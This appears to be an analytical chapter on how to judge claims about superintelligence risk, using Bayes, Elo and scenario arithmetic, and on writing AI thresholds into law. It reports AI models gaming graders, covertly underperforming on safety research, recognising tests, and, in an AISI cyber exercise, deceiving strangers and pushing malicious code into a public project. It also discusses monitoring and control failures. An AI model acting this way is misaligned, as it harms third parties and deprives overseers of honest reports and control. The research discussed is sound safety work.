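Permanence is the weakest point in all three accounts. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still take them back. They describe slow disempowerment as a separate chain in which people transfer authority, lose real influence and then lose any realistic way to recover it. The last step has the least evidence. It might happen through what Hendrycks and Mazeika call enfeeblement, in which people forget how to do things because machines do them. A legal right to switch off a system would then have little value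 if, for example, nobody could run the power grid without it.

Enfeeblement is measurable. If each year a country lost 3% of its remaining ability to run essential services without AI, it would keep 74% after ten years but only 22% after fifty, though no single year's loss would look alarming. Hospitals and electricity companies could track the decline by working without AI for a day each year and recording which tasks their staff could no longer do.

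## Judging claims about systems nobody has built

An electricity company can run a drill to see how it copes without its AI, but claims about superintelligence can't be tested this way because nobody has built one. Some analysts therefore dismiss these claims as guesswork, while others think that waiting for a system to test would be the worst possible mistake.

### Testing at full strength

Developers can safely test a dangerous system only if it is too weak or too confined to do serious damage, but they want to know how it would behave if it were strong and free enough to do that damage. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that safety methods developed before an AI can do such damage have to work the first time they are used on one that can. A system more capable than its testers could defeat them the first time they try it at full strength.

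Trials of weaker systems still help if behaviour changes predictably as systems become more capable. Aircraft engineers put small models in wind tunnels and use known laws to calculate the forces on a full-sized wing. AI developers have no such established laws for predicting a system's dispositions. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it wrote that such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and it now prioritises studying how training produces scheming.

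### Failures missing from the list

A hazard analysis covers only the failures somebody has thought of. Irving John Good, who described the ultraintelligent machine, also published a way to estimate how much a list leaves out, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N failures have occurred, and n₁ of them are the only examples of their kind, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

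Suppose Agent K's maker has recorded 200 failures, and 30 of them are of a kind seen only once. The next failure then has about a 15% chance of being of a kind not yet recorded.

The estimate assumes that the next failure will come from the same system doing the same work. A new release with new abilities breaks that assumption. After the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that anyone who expects AI to do only the things on a fixed list is starting from a bad premise. He is right that no list is complete, but that doesn't mean the missing items include extinction, since most surprises are small. An analyst can also prepare for a failure without foreseeing it. Backups that Agent K can't alter protect a customer from a deletion whether it is mistaken, malicious or of a kind nobody has imagined.

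### Predicting an outcome without the path

Critics often ask Yudkowsky and Soares exactly how a superintelligence would win. The two reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. They compare the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess engine that any amateur can be sure of losing to. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control as the "one easy call" about a technology whose future abilities are hard to imagine.

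Chess ratings show how sure. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a club player rated 1,600 can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against an engine rated 3,600, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half. The formula uses no information about the moves.

However, the ratings summarise a huge number of past games that all began with equal forces. If the engine starts without its queen, a grandmaster with time to think will usually beat it. People begin with the factories, armies and power stations, so greater skill alone doesn't decide who wins. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the real world has no fixed board, and that a better player will find moves its opponents didn't know were possible. The weaknesses in cryptography were moves of that kind. But there are no ratings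 for a game with unknown rules, so with this answer they lose the evidence that made the chess forecast so certain.

The chess comparison also assumes that the two players are already opponents. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* divides the book's argument into three steps: people are on track to build superhuman AI, this AI will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure it uses that power well. Chess is mainly relevant to who would win a struggle for power. Whether there would be a struggle depends on the AI's goals, and people gave Stockfish the goal of winning.

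### Claims that fit any evidence

The forum post *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduces an essay against the book published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. Predictions of AI doom can seem unfalsifiable because believers say an AI is dangerous if it misbehaves in a test, and that it is hiding its intentions if it behaves well.

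We can use Bayes' rule to separate the reasonable part of this from the unreasonable part. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent K would resist a stop order in real use. Agent K is good at recognising tests, so it would pass a staged test 95% of the time even if it were disposed to resist. If it were not, it would pass 99% of the time.

| Result of the test | Chance that Agent K would resist |
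|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| It passes | 19% |
| It fails | 56% |

The analyst can reasonably treat a failure as alarming and a pass as very weak evidence. But they can't become more worried whichever result they get, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average to the original 20%. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever happens should be more worried already, and needs to give the reason.

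A better test would make good behaviour more informative. If a resisting Agent K passed only 30% of the time, because the test closely resembled its normal work, a pass would lower the estimate from 20% to 7%. Anyone who makes a claim about superintelligence can answer the charge that it is unfalsifiable by writing down, before a test, how much each result would change their estimate.

Defenders of the book's main claim could avoid refutation in another way. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes the book's warning as applying to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". If somebody built one and no disaster followed, defenders could say that the technique was new. Yudkowsky and Soares could say which changes to current methods would be large enough to make them reconsider, though they can't be expected to describe a safe method that is still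 unknown.

### Arguments from analogy

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises the book for offering "a daisy chain of thought experiments" in place of the extraordinary evidence its extraordinary claim needs. Thought experiments are a normal way to find out what a set of assumptions implies. They become a problem when an argument uses a resemblance in place of a premise it needs.

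According to Lawfare, the book discusses the billions of numbers inside a model by comparing engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. The comparison supports the claim that nobody can predict what a model will do by reading those numbers, but not the claim that developers are as helpless as parents. Developers can make two copies of a model, change one belief in each and watch what happens, which no parent can do with a child.

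Analysts can check any analogy by naming the mechanism the two cases share, then looking for a difference that would stop that mechanism from working. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments need the same check because they rely heavily on comparisons with electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

### The planning horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor object to looking too far ahead. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they repeat their original essay's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. People at its start could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been "futile". They therefore describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and don't try to predict what comes after it.

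Beyond some horizon, we can't predict a technology in detail, but we can sometimes predict its risks in general terms. Nobody in 1780 could have written a safety standard for power lines. But an observer could have expected stronger steam engines to cause worse boiler explosions without knowing what any later engine would look like. Claims about superintelligence are often of this general kind, so the horizon rules out fewer of them than it seems to.

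The horizon also depends on a forecast that the other side disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor say they needn't look further because they reject "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence. If developers made thirty years of expected progress in five, the world beyond the horizon would arrive before governments had finished preparing for the period within it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

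Some precautions also take longer to put in place than any warning would allow. If diplomats need ten years to negotiate a treaty and clear signs of danger would appear only three years ahead, they have to start seven years before those signs appear. Long lead times don't justify every precaution, however. Even a weak forecast can support a rule that companies must report serious incidents, because the rule imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, but a ban on a whole line of research needs much better evidence.

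### Detailed scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tries to be more specific than abstract argument and broader than tests on existing systems. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. China steals one of the models, and a later model turns out to be misaligned and deceives the people who supervise it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, switches to systems that people can monitor more easily, and keeps control.

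A scenario has to specify who decides what, in which order and roughly when, so readers can find the step they doubt and later compare the scenario with events. It also has to cover details that a general argument about superintelligence can leave out, such as whether a president would intervene or how long a company could keep a discovery secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write a rival scenario. They say in their guide that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within the superintelligence worldview, because people and institutions could still choose radically different futures. When the *AI 2027* authors asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025, which is also a forecast, though a much less detailed one.

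### The probability of a story

Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true. Suppose a path to catastrophe has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is

0.8⁸ = 0.168, or about 0.17

Now suppose there are five independent paths of this kind. The chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.168)⁵ = 0.60

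A reader can be fairly sure that a particular story is false and still think its ending will probably happen. For example, if China never steals a model, *AI 2027* is wrong about an important event, but a company could still lose control of its AI without any theft.

People often misjudge how likely a detailed scenario is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. A second group, asked about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, gave a higher probability. The earthquake scenario can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways such a flood could happen, but it is easier to picture. A vivid scenario can therefore make readers too confident that events will unfold as described. Hearing the scenario criticised can also make them too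 confident that its outcome won't happen, though it could come about in other ways.

The figure of 0.60 holds only if the paths are independent. Most stories about superintelligence share several steps, such as developers building a very capable agent and failing to notice that it is misaligned. The last column below shows the result if all five paths share their first five steps and differ only in the last three.

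| Chance of each step | One path | At least one of five independent paths | At least one of five paths that share five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

When paths share steps, adding more paths soon does little to raise the total. Even with a thousand endings, the total in the middle row couldn't exceed 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The totals are also very sensitive to the probability given to each step, shown in the first column. If one analyst puts each step at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.9, they barely disagree about any single step, but across five independent paths they get 26% and 94%.

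By the same arithmetic, five independent safeguards that each had a 17% chance of preventing a catastrophe would give a 60% chance that at least one worked. If an analyst counts many ways for things to go wrong and only one way for them to go right, that choice largely determines the conclusion.

A scenario is most useful if its writers mark which steps the ending depends on. *AI 2027* could reach its ending without the theft of model weights, but it couldn't get there so soon without the automation of AI research. If AI took over most of that research and progress didn't speed up, the timetable would be wrong, and correcting a detail wouldn't fix it.

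Kokotajlo's earlier record can be judged from his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which forecast the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay is a small sample, and people remember it partly because so much of it came true. Still, the weakness in predicting social effects matters for *AI 2027*, because which of its two endings happens depends on how a company and a government react.

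### Concrete problems in 2016

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues tried to turn abstract warnings into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set aside superintelligence and used the running example of a cleaning robot to discuss accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend.

| Problem | Example with the robot |
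|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up |
| Limited supervision | It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away |
| Unsafe exploration | It tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| New situations | Habits it learned on a factory floor are dangerous in an office |

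Reward hacking is the best known of these. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that gives the answers a test expects without solving the problem. Redwood calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent". It looks more like an attempt to score well than a plan to gain unlimited power.

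"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted kinds of failure years before today's systems existed, which counts in favour of reasoning ahead of the evidence. But it gave no dates or rates, and its categories are broad enough to cover many accidents. It also succeeded by leaving superintelligence out, so its record isn't evidence that a superintelligence would cause extinction.

### The British test in July 2026

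The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw several of these problems in one exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

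Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are not clean estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left.

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Mistakes in the setup also made some versions of the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI says this kind of goal-directed deception was "largely theoretical" until recently.

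This result is a success for abstract reasoning about AI. People had long used it to predict that a capable agent with a hard goal would find harmful means that nobody had suggested to it. But the agents didn't try to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and they showed no sign of seeking power beyond the task. The result therefore fits the weak form of instrumental convergence but not the strong form that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

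The incident also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without solving alignment. They write in their guide that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The technical remedies were simple, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, as well as finer limits on network access. But AISI, a specialist institute, had gone without them because it had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and didn't review that judgement quickly enough. It reports that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. Control may therefore be hard to maintain as models change, even if it is easy to design.

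### Replaying the incident

On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attack did not fall.

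When the researchers asked, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, and it attacked anyway. In its written reasoning, it frequently concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in both directions, so the one-sided errors suggest that the model's reasoning was serving its goal.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The replays started when the agent was already in difficulty, so they measure what Mythos 5 does next in that situation, not how often it gets there. The 83% is therefore consistent with the 21% in AISI's original runs.

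Replays let researchers change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes, which abstract argument cannot do. They also provide evidence against the claim that any sufficiently capable AI would act this way, since models differed so much in the same situation. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but took forbidden actions at a lower rate, which is some evidence against the reply that the other models were just not capable enough.

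### Measuring a cause in training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model trained on scores from an automated grader aims to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't settle this, because the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

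The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by changing the models' beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a job it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

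| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version kept its promise nine times out of ten when it believed honesty would benefit it, so a tester who saw only those runs would have thought it very honest. Tests on the earlier version would also have predicted the later one's behaviour poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust tests on weaker systems because of this kind of change, which here happened within a single training run.

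The gap between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, probably because they discussed honesty and so made it more prominent. Højmark and colleagues taught the beliefs through training because a model given them in its instructions may infer that it is being tested. The results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

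They may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project, a researcher who writes as vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Perhaps the effect needs more training than Olmo 3 received, or perhaps it came from something particular to o3. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on several models with different amounts of training to find out.

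### How a habit spreads without being a target

Training can make a habit more common even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, and they describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

Change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. w measures how strongly training favours the answer, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training favours answers with the trait more than the rest.

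Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers succeed 70% of the time and the others 50%, and each round of training favours answers in proportion to their success. The average success rate is 0.54 and the covariance between thinking about the grader and success is 0.032, so the share of answers with the habit grows by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 percentage points, in one round. If the success rates stay the same, the habit will appear in 88% of answers after ten rounds. If thinking about the grader made no difference to success, the covariance would be zero and the habit wouldn't spread.

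Real training is more complicated than this, because a change that improves one answer also alters others. Soubki and colleagues still found that their estimates closely followed the changes they measured in language models. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several models and training methods. They want measurements to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate discussion of how traits spread.

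*Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, hypothesises that more diverse training makes a model more likely to seek reward. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a trick works in only one training environment, and each round of training there doubles its odds. Each round in any environment multiplies the odds of a general habit of pleasing graders by 1.1. After 100 rounds in the trick's environment, its odds have grown far more than the habit's. If the model instead trains for one round in each of 100 environments, including that one, the trick's odds only double, while the habit's odds grow nearly 14,000 times.

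In *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), Apollo Research says the purpose of this kind of work is to find out which causes of scheming larger-scale training will reduce and which it will make worse. This approach falls between the two methods of risk analysis. Its claims are about models nobody has built, like those of superintelligence-based analysis, but each is based on a measured trend, and results from the next model can contradict it.

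There is already evidence that developers can limit cheating in capable models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Someone who expected cheating to grow steadily with capability should be less confident after these results. But a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on a test of cheating, so the low rates don't show why Astra and Fable rarely cheated. Repeating the experiment with opposite beliefs on the two models would show why.

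### What each approach failed to foresee

Superintelligence-based analysis tended to picture one general ability rising above the human level. It gave little reason to expect that a model might solve open problems in physics and still do ordinary design work worse than freelancers. This unevenness matters for safety because it means that for years AI is superhuman at some dangerous tasks and unreliable at others. A theory about AI that is better than humans at nearly everything is of little use for analysing those years.

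It was also wrong about how far the effects of training spread. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, people working on AI safety had feared that teaching good behaviour would create only "tiny islands" of it. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and to their surprise it became immoral in general, recommending theft and praising Hitler. Some people, including Yudkowsky, took this as a hopeful sign that good behaviour might spread just as widely.

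In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, where cheating was often rewarded. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the normal version, unless the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer. The effects of bad training spread almost without limit in the earlier experiment but stayed within graded tasks in this one. Neither a general theory nor a test of either model alone would have predicted both results.

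System-based analysis can also fail. AISI knew its models and test network well but didn't expect agents to deceive strangers on the internet. Many observers also reasoned from the abilities of existing chatbots and image generators that AI would soon manipulate elections. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists this among the widely predicted risks that have not materialised. Knowing the systems' abilities wasn't enough for these observers to predict how people would use them.

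The guide says that the popularity of chatbot companions surprised most observers, as did some effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. One such effect is "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves warned about addiction and mental health, by analogy with social media, but they note that expecting some kind of harm is different from predicting which harm will occur and how to prevent it.

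A companion chatbot can harm its users without malfunctioning or being better than people at anything. Theorists were asking what an AI would do with great power, and a product tester who grades answers one at a time would probably find most of them kind and harmless. To find the harm in advance, a company would have had to follow users for months and ask what happens to someone whose companion always agrees with them.

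Scenarios can also be right about an event and wrong about its cause. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI secretly undermines safety research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a 2026 finding by OpenAI that the model completed over a third less of a task when the instructions presented it as safety research. The model usually gave no sign that it was holding back. However, an OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model treated such tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them outright. These two causes would need different remedies, even if they did the same harm to safety research.

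### Choosing an approach

Analysts should choose a method based on the decision they have to make and how far the system is from anything they can test.

| Decision | Method | What should change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a firm should let Agent K alter live software | System-based analysis | Agent K reliably recognises tests, or each release behaves very differently from the last |
| Whether a company should train a larger model in the same way | Measured trends in how training changes dispositions | The trends fail to predict the next model |
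| Whether governments should prepare for AI that its overseers can't check | Superintelligence-based analysis, with each premise stated | Such a system becomes available to test in parts, or a premise fails |
| How officials would respond if a laboratory lost control of a model | Several scenarios with different endings | A step that the endings depend on fails to happen, or real incidents supply better evidence |

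System-based analysis should be the default for any decision about a product people can already use, because its mistakes are the easiest to find and correct. Analysts should rely on it less the more test conditions differ from real use. If Agent K behaves well in a sealed copy of a network but is recorded breaking rules in its real work, more tests in the sealed copy are worth little, and the firm should limit what Agent K can reach until somebody can explain the difference.

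Abstract reasoning is useful when evidence would arrive too late to act on. It is a good reason to pay for monitoring, keep the ability to switch systems off and begin slow negotiations early. Even then, it doesn't help much in deciding which of two existing models is safer, since it leads to the same prediction about both.

Analysts on each side can say in advance what evidence would weaken their view. Someone who trusts outside controls should become less confident if agents repeatedly get past well-maintained controls rather than outdated ones. Someone who expects any highly capable AI to resist correction should become less confident if, over several generations, more capable models accept stop orders more reliably in tests they can't distinguish from real work. Both can be observed in systems that companies already run, although the second also requires a way to tell whether a model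 has recognised the test.

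## Writing a definition or threshold into a rule

A law or company policy on AI has to state which systems or activities it covers. Many do this with a threshold, a level of capability, computing power or use at which a rule starts to apply. If the threshold is too low, spam filter makers have to file safety reports meant for developers of the most advanced models. If it is too high, or too vague to enforce, the rule may not cover a dangerous system. Rule-writers can name superintelligence itself, or refer to the computing power used in training, tested capability, use, or the harm a system causes.

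### Superintelligence by name

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a slightly stricter definition than Bostrom's. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

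The statement is a short public appeal, not a draft law, and it leaves open which tasks count, who would judge the consensus and how anyone would measure public support. Politicians have since taken up the idea. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, as Giella (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

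### Computing power used in training

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

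Developers can estimate the number before they start. For most language models,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it. A regulator can check these figures against the hardware used. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averages 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform just over 10²⁵ operations. A project of that size shows up in electricity bills and cloud contracts.

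But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in two years, and equally capable models trained after that will fall below the threshold.

Under the Act, the European Commission can change the threshold or add a model that falls below it to the group, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not belong there. The underlying legal test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore stop meeting this test just because its competitors had improved.

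A single threshold also doesn't suit every kind of model. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Tested capability

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model,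 and during development as well for a Critical one.

These levels reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations does. However, OpenAI wrote them, decides when a model has reached them and can revise them. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The US government is developing its own test under Executive Order 14409, issued in June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as "frontier" models. The scheme is voluntary, and developers can ask in advance whether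 an unfinished model is likely to qualify. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

A capability threshold has the defects of the measure it uses, and it adds a new one because developers usually want high scores, but a company that wants to avoid a rule benefits from a low one. Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of 240 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 53%. The model will score below 50% by chance about 16% of the time. If the company may take the test five times with fresh tasks and submit its lowest score, it will escape the rule about 58% of the time. A rule-writer can prevent this by having someone else run the test and by counting every attempt.

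### Use or setting

The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. Classification under the list depends on what a program is used for, so the same program can be exempt in one office and regulated in another. The list creates no special duties for a program that sorts junk mail, but the program becomes a high-risk system if a company retrains it to sort job applications.

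Inspectors can often verify use by visiting the customer and looking at what the software does. Classifying systems by use works less well for general-purpose agents, which may write code and screen applicants on the same day. It also misses dangers that arise before anyone has bought the product. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, even though AI companies already use their strongest models internally at that stage. If Agent K copied itself to an unlisted server while its maker was still testing it, no customer would yet have used it for anything on the list.

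### Harm caused

A law can also make somebody pay for the damage a system does, whatever kind of system it is. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

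Such a law needs no definition of intelligence and covers failures nobody predicted. But courts act after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 million. A safety measure that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the company would spend at least ten times what it saved. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but it couldn't cover a catastrophe that destroyed the courts and the insurers.

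### Three proposals in Congress

US lawmakers have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act emphasises disclosure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that a reworked version would require audits of recursive self-improvement that happens with little human involvement. This requirement covers an activity inside the company, so it could apply before a model exists. The new version would also override only weaker state laws. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control both houses from January.

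Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The definition of "advanced" is therefore very important, because a model just below the threshold would need no approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

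### The order that renamed AI

The federal government already uses the term "Super Intelligence", but as a new name for artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants, and the order does not change any statute.

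The stated reason for the new term, in the full text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that it "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. A week earlier, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk. Hindustan Times links the change to AI's unpopularity and cites a poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

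Section 3 of the order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). That statute covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives set by people. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* shows that the statute also describes such systems as perceiving an environment, turning those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options.

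A spam filter that learns from examples appears to fit every part of the definition. People set its objective, and it takes in messages, builds a model of junk mail, and decides where each message goes. On this reading, the filter on a federal employee's inbox is Super Intelligence. A hand-typed list of blocked addresses probably isn't, because it involves no automated analysis. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal commentary, concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

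The next day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", unless the law requires otherwise. In the order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, Newsom accuses the federal government of using a new name to distract people from its failure to deal with AI's risks. The order doesn't change which systems California regulates either.

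Trump's renaming has some defenders. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", later wished he had chosen another name (The National, *Typos and anger*, 2026). Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), by a computer scientist, considers "super intelligence" a poor replacement and quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell's prediction that the old name would "grow to become exactly what its field comes to mean". Researchers can wait for a term's meaning to settle, but a company needs to know on the day a law takes effect whether the law applies to it.

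Giella found that by 6 December officials had mostly complied, but several agencies used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but six of the 12 projects on one of its lists have "AI" in their names.

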